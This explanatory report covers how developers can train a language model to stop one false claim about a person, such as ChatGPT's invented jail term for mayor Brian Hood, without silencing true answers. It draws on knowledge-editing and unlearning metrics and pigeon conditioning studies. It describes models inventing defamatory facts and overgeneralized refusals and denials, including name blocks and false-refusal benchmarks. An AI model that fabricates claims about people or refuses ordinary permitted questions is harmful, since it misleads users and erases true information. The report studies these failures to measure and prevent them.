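# How to stop a language model making one false claim without silencing the topic: lessons from conditioning research

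## The problem and the terms used to describe it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes make false statements about real people. A developer who hears of one can train the model further until it stops making that statement. But the effect of the training can spread, so that the model refuses every question about the person or denies true things about them. The case of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, shows roughly what users see when this happens, although a filter caused the result in his case, not training.

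Hood became mayor of Hepburn Shire, northwest of Melbourne, in late 2022. Years earlier, he had worked for Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's Reserve Bank, and had told the authorities about bribes to foreign officials for currency printing contracts. ChatGPT's answers contained the false claim that he had served time in prison for bribery himself. Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023) reports that his lawyers wrote to OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, on March 21, 2023, and gave it 28 days to fix the errors. Hood later told The Courier, a regional newspaper, that the answers ran to five or six paragraphs. Some of these were correct in every name, date and place, but they were followed by the false claim that he had spent 30 months in jail. Much of what ChatGPT produced about him was therefore worth keeping.

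For a time OpenAI seems to have fixed the false claim fairly precisely. In an April 2023 test that Above the Law (2023) quotes, ChatGPT answered that Hood "has not served any prison time" and that it had no information about a bribery charge. The quoted answers don't show whether it still credited him with exposing the scheme. AFP's *Learn to forget?* reports that a new version of the software no longer repeated the falsehood and that Hood never got an explanation. If The Courier's account is right, OpenAI responded to the same complaint by correcting his role in the newer version of ChatGPT and making the older version return an error message to questions about his past.

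By late 2024, users of the ChatGPT app got the error message whenever Hood's name came up. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists him among five people whose names ended the conversation in any context. The others were the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, the television anchor David Faber and the Italian lawyer Guido Scorza. A sixth name, David Mayer, had just stopped triggering the error.

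### What reporters established and what they inferred

The evidence for a filter is good. According to Ars Technica, the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's programming interface, which gives developers access to its models without the chat app. The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) describes the app getting partway through an answer, deleting the text and showing an error. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports the same error when a user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. This behavior fits a check on the app's text from outside the model, because a model that had learned to refuse would have written a refusal. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake.

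Why these people were on the list is much less clear. OpenAI would not discuss individual cases, according to The New York Times' *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*. Ars Technica said the filter "possibly" originated with Hood's complaint, and supposed that complaints about invented facts explained the other names too. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* objected that this was the same speculation everyone else was offering. The Ars reporter, Benj Edwards, replied in the comments that OpenAI knew of his reporting and had not disputed it, but that is weak support because the company declines to discuss any individual case. The link is plausible for Hood, since the block on his name appeared within months of his lawyers' letter, but it is closer to guesswork for the others. Turley had complained in public about a harassment allegation that ChatGPT made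 up, but Zittrain said he had never asked for exclusion, and the name of Mark Walters, a radio host who did sue OpenAI, was not blocked.

Accounts also conflict on how Hood's dispute ended. *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case* (Panichi, 2024) reports that Hood's lawyer confirmed a settlement in which OpenAI agreed to remove the false content. But Hood told The Courier that he gave up the case largely because of the cost.

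The block removed far more than the false claim. ChatGPT users could no longer learn from the app that Hood had exposed the bribery. Turley complained to The New York Times of being "effectively erased", and MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group, wrote in April 2025 that OpenAI had still not fixed this. The block also affected other people with the same names. For example, a teacher could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list that included a student called David Mayer.

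Meta has faced the same complaint as OpenAI. Parvini (2025), in *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta*, reports that the activist Robby Starbuck accused Meta of responding to its chatbot's false statements about him by removing his name from its written answers. A Meta executive conceded that its fix "didn't address the underlying problem".

Blocking a name is easier than blocking a single claim. When a man asked OpenAI to correct his date of birth, the company replied that it could block prompts containing his name, but only by blocking everything else about him too, according to *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it*, a press release from noyb, the privacy group that took up his case. The underlying reason, as the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge explained in *Can a ‘bot’ be held accountable for defamatory statements?* (Sands,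 2023), is that what the model has learned sits in neural networks that are "nothing more than huge lists of numbers". There is no entry for Hood that an engineer could open and amend. Training changes those numbers, so it can in principle correct the claim itself, but it can also change much else that the model has learned.

### Anna Reyes and the methods of correction

Anna Reyes is a fictional mayor. Before she entered politics, she found out that managers at her company were paying bribes and reported them. Two of the managers went to jail, but Reyes faced no charges. A language model answers most questions about her correctly, but when a user asks "Did Anna Reyes go to jail for bribery?" it answers that she did.

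That one false statement is the **target claim**, and the user's question is the **target question**. **Corrective training** is further training meant to change how the model answers about the target claim. The **replacement answer** is what the developer trains the model to say instead. It might be a refusal, "I don't know", a denial, or the true fact that Reyes reported the scheme. Questions whose answers should change with the correction are **in scope**, and all others are **out of scope**. **Overgeneralization** occurs when the model gives the replacement answer to out-of-scope questions.

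Four terms from machine learning come up constantly.

*Fine-tuning* means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. Each example pairs a question with the desired answer, and the training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers it uses to compute its output) to make that answer more probable.

A **refusal** is an answer in which the model declines to give what the user asked for. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. A **false refusal** occurs when a model refuses a question it should answer.

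*Knowledge editing* changes a model so that it gives a new fact in place of an old one, often through a small, calculated change to selected parameters. *ALOE* (2026), a paper on one such method, gives the example of editing a person's birthplace. The edit should also change the model's answers to rewordings of the birthplace question, but not its answer about the person's employer. An edit can be so narrow that the model only memorizes the training question, or so broad that it disturbs other facts.

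*Unlearning* is the attempt to remove a piece of knowledge from a model, with or without replacing it. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses "under-forgetting" for cases where reworded or indirect questions still bring out the knowledge, and "over-forgetting" for cases where the model also loses unrelated knowledge.

The methods differ in how far their effects tend to spread, but the damage can be measured the same way for all of them. **Locality** is the share of out-of-scope answers that a change to the model leaves intact. In *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026), a question passes if the edited model gives the same answer as the original, whether or not that answer is true. If 45 of 50 out-of-scope questions about Reyes pass, locality on that set is 0.9. If the model had Reyes's birthplace wrong before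 the correction and gives the same wrong answer afterwards, the question passes, which is reasonable for a correction meant to fix only one claim.

### Terms from conditioning

Psychologists who study animal learning have long worked on a similar problem. Suppose an experimenter gives a pigeon food for pecking at a green disk. The food is reinforcement if it makes pecking more frequent, and the green light is **S+**, the stimulus present when the experimenter reinforces the response. The pigeon will probably peck at some other colors too. To measure how far the learning has spread, the experimenter shows the pigeon a range of colors and counts the pecks at each. The curve of response strength against distance from the trained stimulus is the **generalization gradient**. It is steep if the pigeon pecks mostly at colors close to green, and flat if it pecks about equally at all the colors.

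If the experimenter also shows a yellow light during training and never gives food for pecking at it, the yellow light is an **S-**, a stimulus in whose presence the response is not reinforced. Training with both an S+ and an S- is called **discrimination training**.

For a language model, this report treats the replacement answer as the response, because that is what the model is learning to produce. The target question is therefore S+, even though the model got it wrong, because the plus sign marks only where training rewards the new answer. The out-of-scope questions that training pairs with their ordinary answers are S-. Each such pair is a **contrast example**, which shows the model where the replacement answer does not belong. "Did Anna Reyes report a bribery scheme?", paired with "Yes", is a **near contrast** because it shares most features with the target question. "What is the boiling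 point of water?" is a **generic contrast**, drawn from unrelated material. The main practical question in planning a correction is which kind of contrast, or what mixture of the two, keeps it narrow.

The comparison has limits. A pigeon has to peck before it gets food, whereas ordinary fine-tuning supplies the wanted answer and makes it more probable. Colors also have a natural scale, the wavelength of the light, but questions don't. "Has the mayor ever served time for paying bribes?" has few words in common with the target question but means the same thing in a conversation about Reyes. "Did anyone go to jail for the bribery Anna Reyes reported?" repeats most of the target question's words but has a different answer. One can still draw a generalization gradient for a model by plotting how often the replacement answer appears as questions get further from the target. But one must first choose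 a measure of distance, and a different measure may produce quite a different curve.

The same training can also be read as suppressing a response the model already has, the false claim. The target question then becomes S-, because the old response is no longer rewarded there, and the questions that keep their ordinary answers become S+. One would plot how often the model still gives its old answers and look for a dip around the target question. This is arguably the more natural description of unlearning methods that only suppress an old answer and don't specify a replacement. When the developer has chosen a replacement, counting that answer directly seems more useful, since the fault to prevent is its appearance in response to the wrong questions. Keeping to one reading matters most, because predictions about where responses will move depend on which question has which label.

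### A narrow correction and two that spread

Suppose the developer corrects the claim about Reyes and then asks the model four questions, the first two in scope and the last two out of scope. In the narrow correction column, the replacement answer is a denial. The other columns show a refusal and a denial that both overgeneralized.

| Question | Before training | Narrow correction | Refusal that spread | Denial that spread |
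|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did Anna Reyes go to jail for bribery? | Yes. | No, she did not. | I can't discuss that. | No, she did not. |
| Has Mayor Reyes ever served time for paying bribes? | Yes. | No, she has not. | I can't discuss that. | No, she has not. |
| Did Anna Reyes report a bribery scheme? | Yes. | Yes. | I can't discuss that. | No, she did not. |
| What office does Anna Reyes hold? | She is a mayor. | She is a mayor. | I can't discuss that. | She is a mayor. |

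All three corrections stopped the target claim, and a developer who asked only the first two questions would count each one a success. The refusal that spread looks to the user much like the block on Hood's name. The denial that spread is easier to miss because it contains no refusals. A test that counts false refusals would not detect it, and the model still talks freely about Reyes's office. The model may have learned something like "answer no when a question mentions Reyes and bribery".

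The wrong denial could well be worse for Reyes than a refusal. A user who gets a refusal knows that an answer is missing and can look elsewhere, but a user who reads that Reyes never reported a bribery scheme gains a new false belief that denies her the most creditable thing she did. Hood's lawyer told Reuters, in discussing the original error, that his client relied on a public record of exposing corporate misconduct. A correction that cleared Hood of the crime by removing him from the story would have taken that record away from him too.

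## Deciding which answers should change and testing the rest

To catch a fault like the denial that spread, a developer has to write questions that would expose it, along with the correct answers, before training starts.

### Writing the claim as a triple

Researchers in knowledge editing usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, or (s, r, o). Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, give the example (Beyoncé, latest album, *Cowboy Carter*). An edit keeps the subject and relation and changes the object. For Reyes, the false claim could be (Anna Reyes, role in the bribery case, convicted offender) and the true fact could be (Anna Reyes, role in the bribery case, person who reported it).

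The choice of relation affects whether the correction can supply a true alternative. Suppose the developer writes the claim as (Anna Reyes, went to jail for, bribery). Reyes never went to jail, so nothing true can replace "bribery" and the correction can only be a negation. Hase and colleagues argue that negations are hard to work with because they often leave several possible worlds open. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, we still wouldn't know where he lived. Likewise, if all we know is that Reyes didn't go to jail, she might have paid a fine, won an acquittal or had no part in the bribery. The triple about her role shows which of these is true. The replacement answer can still be a short "No", but the developer needs the fuller correction to work out what the other answers should be.

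A developer correcting a false claim about a real person can often check the record to see what else is true. In this respect, correcting an error is easier than most editing research. CounterFact, a widely used benchmark introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), consists of 21,919 deliberately false edits, so nobody can look up what else would be true if, for example, the Louvre were in Rome.

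### Sorting the questions by distance

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, identify hard questions both inside and outside an edit's scope. A hard in-scope question takes some reasoning to connect to the edit, and a hard out-of-scope question looks like an in-scope one. They found hard out-of-scope questions by searching for ones similar in meaning to the edited question. For a single claim, a developer can write these out-of-scope questions by hand, changing one part of the triple at a time.

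In the table below, Victor Hale is one of the two managers who went to jail, and Lena Ortiz is another mayor, who has a clean record.

| Group | Example | Right answer | In scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | Has Mayor Reyes ever served time for paying bribes? | No | Yes |
| Consequences | How many people went to jail over the scheme? | Two | Yes, if the model counted Reyes |
| Same words, different proposition | Did Reyes report the bribery? | Yes | No |
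| Other facts about Reyes | What office does Anna Reyes hold? | Mayor | No |
| Same accusation, guilty person | Did Victor Hale go to jail for bribery? | Yes | No |
| Same accusation, innocent person | Did Lena Ortiz go to jail for bribery? | No | No |
| The false rumour | What does this blog post accuse Reyes of? | Bribery | No |
| Unrelated | What is the boiling point of water? | 100°C at sea level | No |

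If the replacement answer is a denial, the test needs questions about guilty people. Ortiz gets a correct "No" whether or not the denial has spread to her, so the fault can't show up in her answer. It can show up in Hale's, because Hale is guilty and a "No" would be wrong. CounterFact's out-of-scope questions resemble the ones about Hale, since they are about other subjects that truly have the same relation to the original object.

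The order of the groups is partly a guess. A question about Reyes's office repeats the name in the target question, while a question about Hale repeats the accusation, and it isn't obvious which is closer to the target. Some evidence suggests that the name matters more. In *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that editing methods had more trouble with questions about the same subject but a different relation than with CounterFact's questions about neighbouring subjects. They suspected that the methods rely too much on the subject. On their version of CounterFact, Mitchell and colleagues' editor gave 96.9% of the required new answers but preserved only 51.4% of the answers that should have stayed the same.

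For the group of other facts about Reyes, *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) has a sensible method for choosing questions. Each question must concern the same person or place as the edit, have an answer the model is likely to know already, and avoid any fact that another edit changes. For an edit about the British head of state, suitable questions would cover Britain's geography, currency or history.

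### Cases that are hard to sort

Consequences can be hard to spot. "How many people went to jail over the scheme?" shares few words with the target question and doesn't mention Reyes, yet a model that counts her among the convicts will answer three. If the untrained model already answers two, that answer should stay, and the question is out of scope. Scope therefore depends on the model as well as the facts. Hase and colleagues similarly say that a benchmark for correcting errors must specify which models have them.

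Other consequences are only probable. For example, it's unclear whether the model should now call Reyes more trustworthy. Hase and colleagues give a similar case, in which learning that an animal is a vertebrate should change one's estimate of whether it is venomous, though it's hard to say by how much. It seems better to read such answers by hand than to score them.

Some questions, such as "How long was Reyes in jail?", assume the claim. They are in scope, but "No, she did not" doesn't fit them, so the right answer rejects the premise.

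A request can also mention the claim without asking whether it is true. A user might ask the model to translate "Anna Reyes went to jail for bribery" into Spanish, or to summarize a blog post that accuses her. The model asserts nothing about Reyes by complying, so these requests are out of scope. Refusing them could hurt Reyes if her staff were using the model to draft a reply to the post. The question "If Reyes had gone to jail, could she still have run for mayor?" is also out of scope, because it is about election law.

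"Why do people say Reyes went to jail?" is a less clear case. An answer that repeats the rumour without calling it false does much of the same harm as the target claim. One workable rule is to accept any answer that reports the rumour and says it is false, and to count the question as in scope if the untrained model endorsed the rumour. Other developers might reasonably choose a different rule. Mitchell and colleagues concede that the correct scope of an edit "may be unknown or ambiguous".

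Even in clear cases, a second person needs to check the labels. Chen and colleagues inspected 128 samples from CounterFact and judged 12.5% of the in-scope examples and 36.9% of the out-of-scope ones to be mislabeled.

### Ripple effects

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) uses the term **ripple effects** for the related facts that should change when one fact is edited. For example, if Lionel Messi changes teams, his league and country of residence may change too. The paper's benchmark, RippleEdits, has about 4,000 edits, with roughly 19 to 27 test questions for each.

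Four of its six criteria test whether related answers change when they should. For Reyes, they would cover logical consequences (does she have a criminal record?), questions that involve other facts about the new object, questions that identify her indirectly ("Has the mayor of her town been to jail?") and other versions of her name. The remaining two test whether other answers stay the same. *Preservation* covers other true answers to the same question, such as a second sibling after an edit adds a new one. *Relation specificity* covers the subject's other facts, such as Reyes's office.

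Cohen and colleagues scored only successful edits and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Even so, after they edited GPT-2 with ROME, a method that rewrites part of one layer of the model, it correctly answered only 26.5% of the questions about logical consequences. It scored 37.6% on relation specificity, which measures whether the model still answers correctly about other facts it knew about the subject.

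Later methods do better, but not reliably. In *SUIT* (2025), a test of 100 edits to well-known subjects, the method AlphaEdit scored 1.000 on other names for the subject, 0.210 on logical consequences and 0.597 on relation specificity. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports relation specificity between 0.41 and 0.65 for edits to LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5, two families of conventional language models. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports averages for five methods on the older model GPT-J. The methods made 62.5% of the changes that should have followed from an edit and damaged 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit alone damaged 71%, compared with about 40% in *SUIT*, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the model and the scoring.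 These results don't predict how fine-tuning with contrast examples would affect answers about Reyes, but they are a good reason to put consequences and other facts about her in separate groups.

### Efficacy, generality and locality

Knowledge editing has three standard scores. Let *f* be the model before the change and *f\** the model after it. **Efficacy**, which some papers call reliability, is the share of edited questions that get the new answer:

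$$\text{Efficacy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[f^*(x_i)=y_i\right]$$

Here *x* is a question, *y* is its new answer, and the bracket counts 1 if the two sides match and 0 otherwise. **Generality** is the same sum over paraphrases of the edited questions. In the same notation, locality over *M* out-of-scope questions is

$$\text{Locality} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[f^*(x_j)=f(x_j)\right]$$

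Efficacy is an average over many edits. With one target claim, the score can only be 0 or 1, so it is more informative to sample many answers to the target question and count the false ones. The score also depends on the rule for success, and *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) describes two. On zsRE, a question-answering dataset, the new answer must be the most probable one, while on CounterFact it only has to be more probable than the old one. An edit can therefore count as a success on CounterFact even if the model's most probable answer is something else.

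Generality tests rewordings but not consequences. Like efficacy, it also gives a perfect score to a model that answers "No" to everything.

Locality is meant to detect that model's failure, but whether it does depends on the test questions. For an edit about the president of Mexico, the sample locality question in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* is "What is the capital of France?" The model whose denial spread would still score a perfect 1.0 on questions like that. Reporting locality separately for each group of questions would fix this. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports two scores for models that read images, one for other questions about the same image and another for unrelated text.

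Many papers also compute locality differently from the formula above, comparing the edited model's answers with an answer key instead of with the original model's answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, checked 2,000 zsRE locality questions and found that, before any edit, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers agreed with the key on only about 33% of them. Even among those answers, 0.5% matched the key exactly, because a model can write "MIT" where the key has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

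Liu and colleagues then varied a setting that limits how much an edit disturbs other knowledge, loosening it by a factor of 10,000. On CounterFact data, the share of questions whose most probable next token (word or piece of a word) stayed the same fell from 95.4% to 74.1%. The two customary scores moved by less than three points, so a developer using them would have missed most of the change. The next token is a crude substitute for a whole answer, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, so with a few hundred questions about Reyes it is better to compare the full answers.

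*KLOD* (2026) splits lost locality into answers that flipped to the edit's new answer and answers that changed in some other way. Across 3,000 edits on zsRE, flips accounted for less than 0.1 percentage points with its proposed method, and nearly all the damage came from other changes. Overgeneralization as defined here covers only the flips. They are probably more common in a case like Reyes's, because "No" or a refusal fits almost any question, unlike the name of a new city. But a developer who counts only flips could miss a model that has started to get Reyes's birthplace wrong, so both kinds of change need to be measured for each group.

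### What broad benchmarks can and can't detect

False-refusal benchmarks test whether a model refuses safe requests that resemble dangerous ones. *XSTest* (2023) attributes such refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning the model overreacts to certain words. One version of Llama 2 refused to explain how to "blow up a balloon", saying the question was not meaningful. OR-Bench runs the same kind of test on a larger scale, using safe prompts that language models wrote to sound harmful.

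These benchmarks measure whether training on refusals has made a model more cautious in general, but they are of little use for testing one claim. None of their prompts concern Reyes, so a model that refused every question about her could get the same score as before. They also wouldn't detect a wrong denial.

Tests of general knowledge also do little to distinguish editing methods. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) used MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, to check for damage after editing, and even the worst method scored only 1.17% below the unedited model. Questions written for the particular edits showed much clearer differences between the methods.

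### Predicting the damage before training

In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) tried to predict damage before training, though they studied unlearning rather than correction. They sorted Wikipedia passages into 10 topics using embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. From each topic they drew 10 "forget sets" of 50 passages. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B unlearn each of the 100 sets with each of three methods. They measured damage as the ratio of perplexity after unlearning to perplexity before, so a ratio of 1 means no change. Perplexity rises as a model assigns lower probability to a text.

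The damage was smaller on text less related to the forget set, but it didn't disappear. With gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the forget set less probable, Llama's average ratio was 5.20 on the forget set, 3.80 on other passages from the same topic and 2.42 on other topics. When the same model and method were tested with multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 points respectively. The two gentler methods gave ratios of only 1.05 to 1.65 on the forget set, so the choice of method mattered at least as much as how closely the text was related.

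For the forecast, Su and colleagues measured how much of the damage leaks from a forget set to an evaluation set. If *R* is the perplexity ratio for each set, the leakage is

$$\text{Leakage} = \frac{\log R_{\text{evaluation}}}{\log R_{\text{forget}}}$$

A value of 0 means no damage spread to the evaluation set, and 1 means the damage there was as large as on the forget set. The averages for Llama above give about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics. Su and colleagues trained standard regression models to predict this number from 80 features of the two sets of texts, such as their lengths, vocabulary and the distance between their average embeddings. That distance was the strongest single feature.

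The paper's figures conflict, so it is unclear how well this works. For UNDIAL, one of the gentler methods, the text reports a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.90 between predicted and actual damage on both models, for topics the predictor had not seen. A table lists 0.59 for Llama under the same kind of test, and 0.54 and 0.56 for the other two methods. It seems safer to plan with the lower figures.

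A developer with one claim to correct can't use the predictor as it stands, because it has to learn from dozens of earlier unlearning runs. Su and colleagues also note that perplexity can miss changes in refusals, and nearly all the question groups for Reyes would fall within just one of their topics. But embedding distances take little compute, and the developer could use them to find the questions closest to the target question, which deserve the most testing. Closeness doesn't determine which answers should change, though. For example, "Did Reyes report the bribery?" would probably be very close to the target question, but its answer has to stay "Yes".

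### How many questions, and what to compare them with

Suppose the group of other facts about Reyes has 200 questions and the corrected model refuses 20 of them, or 10%. If the questions were independent, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{200}} \approx 0.021$$

or about 2.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 14%. Small groups say much less. If the model refuses none of 20 questions, the true rate could still be as high as 14%.

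Questions about one claim aren't independent, though. The 200 questions might be 20 facts in 10 wordings each, and a model that refuses to name Reyes's office in one wording will probably refuse in others. If the correlation between wordings of the same fact is 0.5, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large, and the standard error rises to about 5 points. The 200 questions provide about as much information as 36 independent ones, so adding facts helps more than adding wordings. The developer should also average within each fact before averaging across facts, much as Cohen and colleagues average within each edit. The result still describes only one training run, and the change may spread differently in a run with another random seed.

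These numbers mean little unless the developer has also put the same questions to the model as it was before training. If it already refused 12 of the 20 questions, the training added only 8 refusals, or 4 points. The model may also not have known the answers. Cohen and colleagues could use only 29% of their questions about recent facts with GPT-2, compared with 94% of those about popular subjects with GPT-3. If the model never knew where Reyes was born, a wrong answer about it after training is not evidence that the training did damage.

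The questions themselves can also lower the score. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, put a statement of the edited fact before CounterFact's questions about other subjects. Adding the statement lowered GPT-J's score from 0.83 to 0.63 without any edit, and from 0.79 to 0.33 after a ROME edit. The added sentence alone could therefore account for 20 of the 46 points the edited model lost. The equivalent test for Reyes is to mention her jail rumour and then ask about Hale, using both the untrained and the corrected model.

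## What conditioning experiments show about how far learning spreads

A test can show how far a correction has spread, but not which contrast examples would have kept it narrow. Psychologists can study that question directly by training one group of animals with an S- and another without one, or with a different S-, and comparing the groups' generalization gradients.

### Training with and without an S-

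Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish measured some of the first generalization gradients in pigeons, in *Discriminability and Stimulus Generalization* (1956). They gave the birds food for pecking at a disk lit with a single wavelength (530, 550, 580 or 600 nanometers, depending on the group). The food came at irregular times so that the birds would keep pecking for a while after it stopped. The experimenters then tested each bird without food, showing it 11 wavelengths in random order. Every group pecked most at its own training color and less at the colors on either side. Guttman and Kalish's Scientific American article, *Experiments in Discrimination* (1958), describes a rate of pecking that "declines in proportion to the difference in wavelength".

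They had expected steep gradients in the parts of the spectrum where pigeons are good at telling colors apart, and shallow ones elsewhere. The gradients didn't follow that pattern, so the birds were not pecking at the wrong colors merely because they couldn't see the difference. Other pigeons later learned to peck at 550 nanometers but not at 555. An animal may be able to tell two stimuli apart and still respond to both until training gives it a reason to treat them differently.

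*Effect of Discrimination Training on Auditory Generalization* (H. M. Jenkins and R. H. Harrison, 1960) showed how much an S-, a stimulus that signals no reward, narrows generalization. Pigeons got food for pecking a disk while a 1,000-hertz tone played. For some birds the tone stayed on throughout training, so there was no S-. When tested with tones from 300 to 3,500 hertz, these birds pecked at nearly the same rate whatever the tone. Other birds got food for pecking during the tone but not during silence, and their gradient had a clear peak at 1,000 hertz. In *Generalization gradients of inhibition following auditory discrimination learning* (1962), Jenkins and Harrison used a 950-hertz tone as the S-, which made the gradient much steeper.

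Silence corresponds to a generic contrast example. It has no frequency, so the training didn't require the birds to learn which tone had come with food, but they learned it anyway. The 950-hertz tone, which corresponds to a near contrast example, had a larger effect. These results are probably the simplest argument for training a correction with contrast examples, including some near ones.

The flat gradient is harder to reconcile with Guttman and Kalish, whose pigeons were never shown a second, unrewarded color (an S-) in training and still pecked most at the color they had trained on. A plausible reason for the difference is that a pigeon looks at the disk as it pecks, whereas a tone that never stops is part of the background.

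An S- narrows learned fear in people too. In *Role of Cue Training, Context, and Stimulus Intensity on Fear Generalization*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) analyzed ratings from 99 people who had learned to expect an electric shock after a medium-sized circle. About half of them had also seen a safe circle, either the smallest or the largest of 11 sizes. They all rated how likely a shock was after each size, and those who had never seen a safe circle gave higher ratings overall. Even a safe circle very different in size from the dangerous one therefore lowered people's expectation of shock, although 59 of the 99 said they had judged by a linear rule, such as larger circles being more dangerous.

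### Shepard's law

Roger Shepard, in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science* (1987), proposed that gradients from many species and many kinds of stimuli have the same shape if one measures distance in the right way:

$$g(d)=e^{-kd}$$

Here *g*(*d*) is the probability that a response learned to one stimulus also occurs to another at distance *d*, and *k* sets how quickly that probability falls with distance. Each equal step away multiplies the probability by the same factor, so if one step halves it, three steps take it to 50%, then 25%, then 12.5%.

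The distance between two stimuli here is psychological rather than physical. Differences in wavelength can't measure it, because pigeons' generalization gradients are consistently steeper in some parts of the spectrum than in others. Shepard inferred the distances from the responses, using a statistical method that places two stimuli close together if animals or people often treated them alike. The fit could have failed even though the distances came from the same responses they were used to explain, because one curve and a space of few dimensions had to fit all the pairs of stimuli at once.

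Shepard also gave a reason for the exponential shape. Suppose an animal finds that one stimulus leads to food. Some range of similar stimuli probably leads to food too, but the animal doesn't know how wide the range is or where it starts. If the range has width *s* and is equally likely to lie anywhere that includes the trained stimulus, the chance that it also includes a stimulus at distance *d* is 1 − *d*/*s*, or zero if *d* is greater than *s*. Averaging over the possible widths, where *p*(*s*) is the probability of each, gives

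$$g(d)=\int_d^\infty p(s)\left(1-\frac{d}{s}\right)ds$$

If *p*(*s*) = *k*²*s*e^(−*ks*), which makes very narrow and very wide ranges unlikely, the integral is exactly e^(−*kd*). Shepard found that many other choices of *p*(*s*) give much the same curve.

The same reasoning can be extended to an S-, which rules out every range wide enough to reach it. With the same *p*(*s*) and an S- at distance *c*, the gradient between S+ and S- becomes

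$$g(d)=\frac{e^{-kd}-e^{-kc}}{1-e^{-kc}}$$

Suppose again that each step halves the response when there is no S-. The response one step from S+ is then 50% without an S-. With an S- on the same side, it is 47% if the S- is four steps from S+ and 33% if it is two steps from S+. On this calculation a nearer S- is always better, but it helps only on its own side. The response one step from S+ in the opposite direction is still 50%, because under this *p*(*s*) an S- on the right is no evidence about how far the range extends to the left.

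The calculation assumes that the animal learns the S- perfectly. It also puts the strongest response at S+, but experimenters sometimes find it elsewhere.

### Spence's theory and peak shift

Kenneth Spence had offered an older account in *The Differential Response in Animals to Stimuli Varying Within a Single Dimension* (1937). In his theory, reward at S+ builds up a tendency to respond, called excitation, which is greatest at S+ and falls away around it. Responding without reward at S- builds up an opposite tendency, inhibition, which is greatest at S-. The response to any stimulus *x* depends on the difference:

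$$R(x)=E(x)-I(x)$$

The invented numbers below show what can happen when S+ is 550 nanometers and S- is 560.

| Wavelength (nm) | Excitation | Inhibition | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 | 60 | 5 | 55 |
| 540 | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| 550 (S+) | 100 | 45 | 55 |
| 560 (S-) | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| 570 | 60 | 45 | 15 |

The strongest response is at 540, a color that never came with food. It gets nearly as much excitation as 550 and much less inhibition.

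Harley Hanson tested the theory in *Effects of Discrimination Training on Stimulus Generalization* (1959). He rewarded pigeons for pecking at a 550-nanometer light and gave each of four groups a different unrewarded wavelength (the S-), at 555, 560, 570 or 590 nanometers. Gray (1970) reports in *The post-discrimination gradient as a function of discrimination training* that the strongest response moved away from the S- in 21 of the 24 birds, an effect called **peak shift**.

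Spence's theory did less well on the details. It predicts a larger shift when the S- is closer to the S+. Hanson thought he had found this, but Gray points out that the average gradients of all four groups peaked at the same wavelength, 540 nm. The theory also predicts lower peaks after discrimination training, because inhibition can only take responses away. But Hanson's birds pecked more at their new peak than birds trained without an S- pecked at theirs.

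If questions behaved like wavelengths, peak shift could make a correction cause new errors. Suppose the developer trains the model to answer "No" to the target question about Reyes, and the only contrast example is "Did Anna Reyes report a bribery scheme?", with the answer "Yes". The model might then give its strongest "No" to questions that are less about reporting and more about crime than the target question is. Some of those are in scope, such as whether Reyes is a convicted criminal, and a stronger denial there does no harm. But "Did Victor Hale go to jail for bribery?" might lie in the same direction, and a "No" there would be false because Hale did go to jail for bribery.

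Peak shift doesn't always occur, so it isn't clear how much to rely on this. Gray rewarded pigeons for pecking at a vertical line but not for pecking at a line tilted by 30, 45 or 60 degrees. None of the 15 birds showed a shift. Gray also describes three earlier studies with tilted lines that failed to find one, and notes that journals seldom publish negative results. But two other teams did find peak shift with tilted lines, and a third found it with tones in rats.

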